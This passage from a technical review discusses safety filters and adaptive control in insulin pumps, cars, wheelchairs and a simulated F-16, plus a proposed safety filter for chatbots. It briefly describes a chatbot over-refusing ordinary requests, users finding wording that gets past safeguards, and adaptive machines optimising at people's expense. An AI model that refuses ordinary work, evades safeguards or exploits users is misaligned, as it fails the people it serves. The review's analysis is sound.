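BarrierIK did not clearly reduce the number of collisions compared with the penalty version, but those that occurred were shorter and shallower. The shelf test was deliberately hard, with a target path that cut through the edges of the frame. Collisions remained because the software updates the arm in separate steps and simplifies the geometry at each one, so it satisfies the barrier condition only approximately. It also ignores the speed of obstacles. The moving obstacles in the test never exceeded 2.5 centimetres per second, while a person's hand can easily move 40 times as fast. In that test, BarrierIK also moved the arm less smoothly, with 62% more jerk in the joints than the penalty version.

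Ten people then used virtual reality to put three cubes in a basket, in a cluttered scene. They tried each of the three versions with and without blended assistance. Assistance tended to increase collisions when the software ignored obstacles or only penalised closeness to them. With assistance, BarrierIK led to fewer collisions than the other two versions, but BarrierIK without assistance had the fewest of all. Most versions had a success rate of about 80%.

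Participants were split between preferring BarrierIK with assistance and preferring the version with neither assistance nor obstacle avoidance. Their workload ratings did not differ statistically significantly between versions, which is unsurprising with ten people. The results suggest that a filter can undo some of the harm from blending, but the assistance may not have been worth having in this task.

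A filter also cannot determine which way the user wanted to go. If blending steers the wheelchair straight at the pillar, the smallest change that prevents a collision may be to stop in front of it. The user is then stuck, whereas Trautman's method would have taken them past the pillar on the left.

### Filters for conversation

In 2024, Bajcsy and Fisac proposed using safety filters for chatbots and other general AI systems. Until then, engineers had built such filters only for physical systems. In the proposed design, the state is the AI system's internal representation of the conversation, and the action is the system's next reply. The permitted human actions are whatever the user might plausibly say or do in response.

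The filter has three parts. A fallback policy chooses replies solely to avoid serious harm. A monitor checks whether the fallback could still avoid harm after the proposed reply, and an intervention rule replaces the reply if the fallback could not. To find the worst plausible user response, engineers would train a simulated user, or "virtual adversary", to cause harm using only responses in the permitted set.

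In the example of the child and the microwave, the virtual adversary chooses a metal bowl, which could start a fire. The filter therefore changes the reply to specify a microwave-safe bowl. A program that checked only the wording of the original reply might not flag it.

Someone has to specify what counts as harm before a safety filter can prevent it. Bajcsy and Fisac suggest combining designers' rules, the common sense that language models have learned, direct feedback from users (such as telling the system about an allergy) and needs that the system infers from users' behaviour. As an informal test of common sense, they showed GPT-4 a conversation about making popcorn and asked if the user might have come to harm. It replied that the dish might be unsuitable, steam might build up and four minutes might be too long. These concerns are sensible, but a monitor that rejected every reply with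 some potential for harm would reject most recipes. The failure set has to include a kitchen fire but not a burnt snack, and a language model's list of risks does not make that distinction.

The internal state also has to represent what matters for safety. Two children may type identical messages when one has only metal bowls and the other only glass ones. The chatbot's state is then the same for both, so the filter has to account for both kinds of bowl, which it can do only if the model has learned that both are possible. Engineers can check a car's equations by measuring how it brakes, but they have no comparable equation for how a conversation will continue. The theorem also covers only failures that the AI system infers, so the guarantee can still hold when a child starts a fire because the system did not infer that the bowl might be metal.

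The hardest premise to satisfy is that a safe reply exists for every plausible response. Telling a child to use a microwave-safe bowl does not help if the child cannot tell which bowls are safe. Refusing to help may not be safe either, because a hungry child might try the stove instead. If every reply can lead to harm under some permitted response, the conversation starts outside the safe set and the theorem gives no guarantee.

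Bajcsy and Fisac allow designers to exclude reckless behaviour, such as a user knowingly doing something harmful. RSS similarly excludes reckless drivers, but the chatbot has to judge what the user understands, and a six-year-old may understand very little about microwaves. Without such exclusions, the chatbot could refuse ordinary requests, a version of the freezing robot problem. It can sometimes avoid this by asking what the bowl is made of or whether an adult is at home, which does little harm and leaves the filter fewer possibilities to cover.

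Bajcsy and Fisac concede that learned components will probably allow only statistical assurances for the foreseeable future, so rare but very serious failures could still occur. If a filter failed in one of every million conversations, 100 million conversations a week would produce 100 failures a week. The failure rate could also rise after release, because some users look for wording that gets past a chatbot's safeguards and share what they find.

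## Adaptive control and the person's response to it

Developers can change a chatbot's safeguards when users find a way past them. Adaptive control makes such changes automatically, adjusting its rules or parameters in response to what the machine observes during use.

A machine can adapt its forecasts, its assistance or its safety limits, and a mistake in each has different consequences. An insulin pump adapts its forecasts if it learns that a wearer's glucose rises more after breakfast than after dinner. It adapts its assistance when it changes the dose. It adapts a safety limit if it raises the largest dose it will deliver to someone who has started eating more. If a bad forecast leads the pump to calculate a dose of 15 units, a fixed limit of 10 blocks it, but a limit that has been raised to 20 lets it through.

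### An insulin controller that acts on forecasts

Dong and colleagues used their predictive monitor to adapt assistance. The controller built into their diabetes simulator delivers the same basal insulin at every step and a bolus at every meal. They modified it to change the amount of basal insulin and the timing of the bolus.

The basal dose depends on the lower ends of the robustness intervals for two requirements, glucose above 70 mg/dL and glucose below 180. In terms of the forecast, the rules are:

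| Worst case in the forecast | Basal insulin |
|---|---|
| Below 50 mg/dL | None |
| 50 to 70 mg/dL | 80% of normal |
| Within 70 to 180 mg/dL | Normal |
| 180 to 250 mg/dL | 120% of normal |
| Above 250 mg/dL | 150% of normal |

The rules for low glucose take priority. If an uncertain forecast runs from 45 to 260 mg/dL, the pump stops basal insulin, which makes sense because a severe low is the more urgent danger. Dong and colleagues set the thresholds and percentages by hand, following medical guidelines, so a tiny change in the forecast can change the dose a lot. The pump delivers 80% of the normal rate when the lowest forecast value is 51 mg/dL, but nothing when it is 49.

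The bolus rule draws on research showing that insulin works better when people take it 15 to 30 minutes before a meal. The controller starts checking glucose at a set time before each planned meal, such as 45 minutes before. It can give the bolus early if current and predicted glucose are both at least 70 mg/dL, and otherwise waits until the meal.

Dong and colleagues compared the two controllers over seven simulated days, with ten virtual patients in each age group. In the table, p is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the controllers were equally good. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05.

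| | Adults | Adolescents | Children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in range, original | 90.9% | 80.9% | 63.6% |
| Time in range, adaptive | 96.3% | 85.2% | 74.8% |
| p for time in range | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Time below 70 mg/dL, original | 4.8% | 4.2% | 29.4% |
| Time below 70 mg/dL, adaptive | 2.4% | 3.3% | 19.3% |
| p for number of hazards | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.33 |

Time in range improved significantly in all three groups. The average number of hazards, meaning episodes of low or high glucose, also fell in all three, but significantly only for adults. Ten patients are too few to detect a moderate effect reliably, so the results for adolescents and children do not show that the controller fails to prevent hazards. The children gained the most time in range, about 2.7 hours a day, but still spent 4.6 hours a day (19%) below 70 mg/dL, nearly five times the common clinical limit of 4%.

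The comparison cannot separate the effect of the basal rules from that of the earlier boluses, because the adaptive controller used both. It also sets a low standard, because the original controller never reduces basal insulin, whereas pumps already on the market can pause it when they predict low glucose. The results therefore support acting on forecasts over ignoring them, but do not show that a graded response is better than a simple pause. Dong and colleagues describe the controller as a proof of concept.

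### A missed dose and a skipped meal

The simulated patients eat as planned, and the controller has the meal times in advance, so the tests do not show how well the basal rules work when a bolus is missing.

At 10 grams of carbohydrate per unit of insulin, a 60-gram meal needs 6 units. This is a realistic amount, since *Toward Trustworthy Diabetes Technologies* reports that the same simulator's controller gives about 6 units for a 75-gram meal. If the pump never delivers the bolus, the basal rules let it raise the basal rate by at most 50%. With a normal rate of 1 unit an hour, that adds half a unit an hour, so supplying the missing 6 units takes 12 hours.

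Even 12 hours is an underestimate, because the increase drops to 20% once the worst case in the forecast is below 250 mg/dL. Suppose glucose has reached 300 mg/dL and each unit lowers it by 30. If we ignore the width of the forecast and the delay before insulin acts, the pump takes 3.3 hours to bring glucose down to 250 and another 11.7 hours to reach 180. It then returns to the normal rate without delivering the last 2 units. In practice the wearer would probably eat again before then, and the next bolus would include a correction.

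A pump that gives automatic correction boluses can respond much faster, though still only after glucose has started to rise.

Giving the bolus early creates the opposite danger. Suppose glucose is 120 mg/dL, the pump delivers 6 units before dinner, and the wearer then gets a phone call and skips the meal. The pump can stop basal insulin, but that withholds only 3 units over the roughly three hours when a mealtime dose has most of its effect. The other 3 units could lower glucose to about 30 mg/dL unless the wearer eats something.

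One compromise is to split the dose. A pump could give 1.5 units in advance, which would take glucose no lower than 75 mg/dL if the wearer ate nothing, and the other 4.5 once they confirm they are eating. This loses some of the benefit of an early bolus, but a cancelled dinner would no longer cause an emergency.

### When a controller changes its own data

A controller's actions also affect its later forecasts. If the training data came from the original controller, each patient's basal rate was constant, so the network had no examples of what happens when a pump stops basal insulin. The adaptive controller stops basal insulin and then relies on the network to predict what follows.

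A network that forecasts glucose accurately can still wrongly predict that insulin raises it. Ibrahim, Banjar and colleagues (2026) explain in *Forecasting accuracy is not enough* that people often take insulin when their glucose is already high or rising, so a network may learn that insulin precedes high glucose. They trained networks on recordings from 13 people in Manchester and repeated the work with 12 people from an Ohio dataset. They then tested how each forecast responded to changes in the insulin input. Their physiology-based network predicted higher glucose after more insulin. Adding a training penalty for such forecasts corrected this.

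Ordinary accuracy scores would not have revealed the problem. Repeating the last glucose reading gave a smaller error one and two hours ahead than any of the networks, although that method ignores insulin. Ibrahim and colleagues tested only whether forecasts moved in the right direction, so a network could pass and still be wrong about how much or how quickly insulin lowers glucose.

In a controller like that of Dong and colleagues, a network that had wrongly learned that insulin raises glucose could cause repeated increases in insulin. A forecast of 190 mg/dL would raise the basal rate, the extra insulin would raise the next forecast, and the rate would rise again. The 150% cap on the rate would limit the harm. There is no evidence that their network has this fault, but it would be sensible to test how its forecasts respond to different doses before using the controller on a patient.

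Retraining the network on recordings from the adaptive controller could also make it underestimate the risk of lows. Suppose a certain glucose pattern leads to a low in 80 of 100 cases, and pausing insulin prevents 70 of those lows. The new recordings then contain only 10 lows after that pattern. Unless the network separates the effect of the pause from that of the pattern, it will predict that the pattern is fairly safe, and the controller will stop pausing insulin when the pattern appears.

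### Smoother driving in simulation

Dong and colleagues applied the same idea to their car-following simulation, which limits acceleration and braking to 6 metres per second squared. If the forecast contains hard braking, the controller immediately brakes slightly more to avoid braking hard later. If the forecast contains sharp acceleration, the controller adjusts the throttle instead.

| | Cautious driver, original | Cautious driver, adaptive | Aggressive driver, original | Aggressive driver, adaptive |
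|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of hazards | 4.88 | 0.51 | 4.18 | 0.52 |
| Average following distance | 14.5 m | 20.0 m | 12.6 m | 20.3 m |
| Average speed | 4.46 m/s | 4.40 m/s | 4.67 m/s | 4.36 m/s |

Hazards fell by about 90% and the cars left more room, with little loss of speed. Dong and colleagues did not report significance tests, and the average speed was only about 16 km/h.

Much of the improvement may come from the adaptive controller's cap on the brake and throttle rather than from forecasting. The cap limits both to 60% of their full range, which by itself makes hard braking and sharp acceleration less likely. A fair test would give the original controller the same cap.

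The cap could also be dangerous in an emergency. If full braking slows a car at 9 metres per second squared and 60% braking slows it at 5.4, the stopping distance from 30 metres per second increases from 50 to 83 metres. The published rules release the brake completely below a minimum speed, so a car following them literally could not stop behind a stationary lorry.

The rules also respond less strongly to a worse forecast. When the controller predicts hard braking, it increases the recent average braking by the fraction 1/(v + 3), where v is how far the worst case exceeds the limit. If v is 3 metres per second squared, the increase is 17%, but if v is 9, it is only 8%. This might suit a smooth ride, but avoiding a collision requires a larger increase when the forecast is worse.

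### How a safety limit can drift

A safety limit that adapts to recent behaviour can also adapt to a fault. For example, a pump might reject any bolus more than 1.5 times the average of the last ten, to catch typing errors. If a fault makes each bolus 5% larger than the one before, the average rises too, and the pump accepts every dose. At three boluses a day, the doses double in five days. A limit fixed at 1.5 times the average from before the fault would block the ninth faulty bolus, on the third day.

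Uzun and Yildiz (2026), in *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control*, studied this problem in aircraft where the commands of a pilot and an automated assistant add up. A safety filter keeps the pilot's workload between two limits, because too little work can make a pilot lose track of the situation and too much can overwhelm them. They define workload as

workload = (pilot's command)² + (rate of change of the command)²

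An earlier version of the filter calculated the limits from the aircraft's actual motion. If the assistant pushed the nose the wrong way, the pilot had to push back, which changed the measured workload. The limits then moved with it, so the filter kept allowing the faulty assistance.

Their solution starts with an unassisted baseline. The software simulates the same pilot and aircraft with the assistance off, from the moment when the real assistance begins. With x for the actual state, x̄ for the baseline state, r for the target pitch angle and y for the assistance, the two evolve as

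dx/dt = A·x + B_r·r + B·y

dx̄/dt = A·x̄ + B_r·r

The workload limits depend on the baseline, so a fault in the assistance cannot move them. Subtracting the second equation from the first shows how the deviation e = x − x̄ changes:

de/dt = A·e + B·y

The target cancels out, so in this model only the assistance can make the aircraft deviate from the baseline. When the assistance is off, the deviation decays if the pilot and aircraft are stable together.

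The second part is a deviation barrier, which keeps the actual state close to the baseline:

η² − eᵀWe ≥ 0

Here eᵀWe measures the size of the deviation, and η sets the largest size allowed. Uzun and Yildiz choose the matrix W so that this measure never grows while the assistance is off. In a one-dimensional version with de/dt = −e + y and a maximum deviation of 0.1, the filter would allow assistance y of no more than 0.1 when e reaches 0.1, because anything stronger would push the deviation past the limit.

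They also calculate how much a permitted deviation can alter the workload's rate of change, and widen the workload limits accordingly. The filter then chooses the assistance closest to what the automation proposed that satisfies both workload limits and the deviation barrier. In the model, this is always possible because turning the assistance off satisfies all three conditions.

### Four faults in a simulated F-16

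Uzun and Yildiz tested the filter on a simulated F-16 whose pilot had to follow a changing pitch angle. The assistant was a copy of the pilot model. In four of the five tests, it developed a fault as soon as it was switched on. The table gives the change in tracking error compared with the pilot flying alone:

| Assistance | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Working normally | −30% | −13% |
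| Command drifts steadily | +14% | +1% |
| Command freezes | +8% | −1% |
| Command has the wrong sign | +62% | +11% |
| Command is 35 times too strong | +77% | −13% |

The filter prevented most of the harm from every fault, but it also removed more than half of the benefit of normal assistance. It altered the assistant's commands 58% of the time even when there was no fault. A larger η would preserve more of the benefit but allow faults to cause more harm.

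The simulated pilot followed the same equations as the baseline, so the tests do not show what happens when the pilot model is wrong. If a tired pilot responds more slowly than the model predicts, the difference would count as a deviation caused by the assistance, and the filter might restrict help just when the pilot needs it. A gust of wind would have a similar effect, since the baseline aircraft does not encounter it. Restarting the baseline from the aircraft's current state would remove these errors, but the new baseline would include any deviation caused by a fault, and frequent restarts would bring back the drift.

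The software also needs the target, r. When a pilot is following a prescribed pitch angle, that angle is the target. But a driver who drifts towards the next lane may or may not intend to change lanes, and the baseline depends on which is true.

Even with a perfect model, turning the assistance off may not be safe. Uzun and Yildiz assume a well-trained pilot who can control the aircraft alone, and their simulated F-16 has a separate stabilising controller that stays on. The drivers in San Antonio and Philadelphia were not ready to take over like this. If a hands-free car stopped steering whenever it detected a problem, a driver looking at a phone might leave the road before noticing. This kind of car needs a different fallback, such as slowing down in its lane with the hazard lights on. The Tandem Mobi recall showed that an insulin pump cannot safely stay stopped for long either.

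### Two learners in one loop

In mutual adaptation, the person and the machine each learn from the other. Two learners who would each do well alone can overcorrect when they adapt together. Suppose an insulin pump wearer's glucose settles at 180 mg/dL after breakfast instead of 120, so they need 2 more units of insulin. If the wearer and the pump each add 2 units the next day, glucose falls to 60. If both then remove 2 units, it returns to 180, and the cycle can repeat indefinitely.

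If the person corrects a fraction p of each day's error and the machine corrects a fraction m, then

new error = (1 − p − m) × old error

Each day, the person corrects p times the glucose error and the machine corrects m times the same error. The error shrinks only if p + m is between 0 and 2. If each corrects 1.2 times the error, either alone would shrink it to a fifth of its size each day, but together they multiply its size by 1.4. If the person corrects the whole error and the machine corrects a fifth of it, with a target of 120, glucose goes from 180 to 108 and then to 122.

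*Neural Plasticity in Sensorimotor Brain–Machine Interfaces* reports that more detailed models also become unstable when the two learning rates do not match. In simulations in *A Framework for Optimizing Co-adaptation in Body-Machine Interfaces*, however, mutual adaptation reached a stable result sooner than the user learning alone, and a fairly broad range of learning rates for the machine worked well.

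An experiment at the University of Washington tested how the speed of a program's adaptation affects the people using it. Fourteen participants used their forearm muscles to make a cursor follow a moving target. Electrodes on the arm measured muscle activity, and a program called a decoder turned it into cursor movements. The decoder recalibrated every 20 seconds, by larger or smaller amounts. Orange's *Co-adaptation when the algorithm learns too fast for humans* reports that participants did worse when the decoder adapted quickly, and that they also changed their own muscle strategies less. Orange attributes this to the decoder changing faster than participants could learn to use it.

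The worse performance is clear evidence that a machine can adapt too fast. The finding about the participants' own learning is less certain. *On the Identifiability of User Adaptation in Co-Adaptive Neural Interfaces* (Waggoner, 2026) proves that the method used to measure this learning cannot, in general, separate a change in the person from a change in the situations they face. For example, someone might push with 1 newton for every centimetre of error, but never more than 10 newtons. If a change in the machine then makes the errors 20 centimetres, they push with only 10 newtons, or half a newton per centimetre. They seem less responsive, although they are still following the same rule.

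Letting the person and the robot adapt to each other can also help. *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (2017) reports an experiment with 51 people in which the robot sometimes had a better way to do the task than the one the person preferred. The robot kept to the better way with people who were willing to adapt and followed the preference of those who were not. This led to significantly better choices than always following the person's preference, and people's trust in the robot stayed high.

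In *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance*, ten people and a robot settled into stable strategies while the robot estimated each person's goals. After a person began to participate actively, the estimate took about 15 seconds to level off. That delay may be fine for physical therapy, but it may be too long for driving, because a car at 30 metres per second travels 450 metres in that time.

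Merel, Pianto and colleagues (2015) proved in *Encoder-Decoder Optimization for Brain-Computer Interfaces* that, under their assumptions, even successful mutual adaptation cannot outperform the best possible fixed decoder with a user who learns to use it perfectly. Designers rarely know the best fixed decoder for a particular person, so adaptation may still be the practical way to find it. Once it has been found, there is a good case for slowing the machine's adaptation.

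### Patients who respond to adaptive software

Results from diabetes care are mixed. UVA Center for Diabetes Technology's *CDT Researchers Find the Future of Diabetes Management Isn't Automation* (2026) describes a six-month trial with 72 people who used automated insulin delivery. Each could try out treatment decisions on a "digital twin", a computer model of their own metabolism and behaviour. The system also adapted its recommendations to their data. The share of time their blood glucose was in the target range rose from 72% to 77%. This before-and-after comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from the changing recommendations, what people learned with the simulations, or the extra attention.

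Adaptation can also make people trust a machine less. The review *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* describes a crossover trial of an adaptive bolus calculator for people who inject insulin. The 33 participants in the analysis used the adaptive calculator and an ordinary one for 12 weeks each. They accepted 78.7% of the adaptive calculator's mealtime doses, compared with 93.5% of the ordinary one's, and when they changed a dose, they cut the adaptive calculator's by more. The adaptive calculator did not improve daytime time in range.

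Perhaps the adaptive doses were worse, or perhaps people were wary of doses that kept changing. Either way, the wearers' corrections affect what the software learns. If someone regularly cuts a recommended 8 units to 6 and ends up with high glucose, software that calculates as if they took all 8 will recommend a higher dose, and the wearer may then trust it even less.

### Actions that test a person's intentions

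A machine can sometimes learn more by acting than by watching. A probing action is one the machine takes at least partly to find out how a person will respond. Waggoner proposes small random changes to the decoder, because their timing does not depend on what the person is doing, so a consistent response to them reveals something about the person. Small random changes in insulin doses could similarly help to correct a forecaster that predicts the opposite of insulin's real effect.

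Suppose a car is drifting out of its lane and its software gives a 20% probability that the driver is falling asleep. The car applies a gentle steering torque. If 80% of alert drivers react within a second but only 10% of sleepy ones do, a lack of reaction raises the probability of sleepiness to

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 53%

A reaction lowers it to 3%. The probe is useful if the car would sound an alarm and slow down at 53% but leave the driver alone at 3%. If the car would sound the alarm in both cases, the probe achieves nothing.

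A probe also takes time. In the opening example, the lorry is 150 metres away and the car needs 75 metres to stop, so waiting a second for the driver's reaction uses 30 of the 75 spare metres. If the lorry is only 90 metres away, the same wait causes a crash at 13 metres per second. In that case, the car should brake first, or at least start braking while it waits.

Some probes change the intention they are meant to reveal. A car that slows down to find out whether a waiting driver wants to turn could persuade the driver to turn. Brief braking had this effect in Zgonnikov and colleagues' simulator.

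An insulin probe small enough to be safe may provide very little information. An extra 0.3 units lowers glucose by about 9 mg/dL. If glucose after meals varies with a standard deviation of 30 mg/dL, estimating that effect with a standard error of 3 mg/dL takes about 200 meals with the extra insulin and 200 without, which is more than four months at three meals a day. The effect of an extra 3 units would be much easier to detect, but that dose could lower glucose from 120 to 30 mg/dL. Asking "Have you eaten?" is a much safer probe, as long as the pump doesn't ask so often that the wearer stops answering.

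Probing can also work against the person. Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023) tested this in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, using three experiments with 20 people each. Participants moved a mouse or a finger to make a bar on a screen as short as possible. The bar's height depended on their own action h and on a hidden action m, which the machine chose to reduce a different cost:

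machine's cost = ½m² − hm + h²

For any human action, this cost is lowest when m equals h. In the first experiment, the machine adjusted m to reduce its cost. When it adjusted slowly, the two settled at the Nash equilibrium. When it adjusted quickly, it matched each human action almost at once, so the person was in effect choosing both actions, and the result shifted in the person's favour.

In the other two experiments, the machine tried two slightly different rules for responding to the person, compared the results and updated its rule. In the second experiment, it used the comparison to estimate how the person responded and then chose its best reply, which again shifted the result in the person's favour. In the third, it changed its rule in whichever direction improved its own result. The result moved to the machine's optimum and left participants worse off, even though they were still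 making the best choices available to them.

These games had one number on each side, but a self-driving car could learn in a similar way. If it tried slightly bolder merges and kept the ones that shortened its journey, it could learn to push in front of drivers who brake to avoid a crash. Those drivers would be acting sensibly, and the car's data would show that bolder merges shorten its journey.
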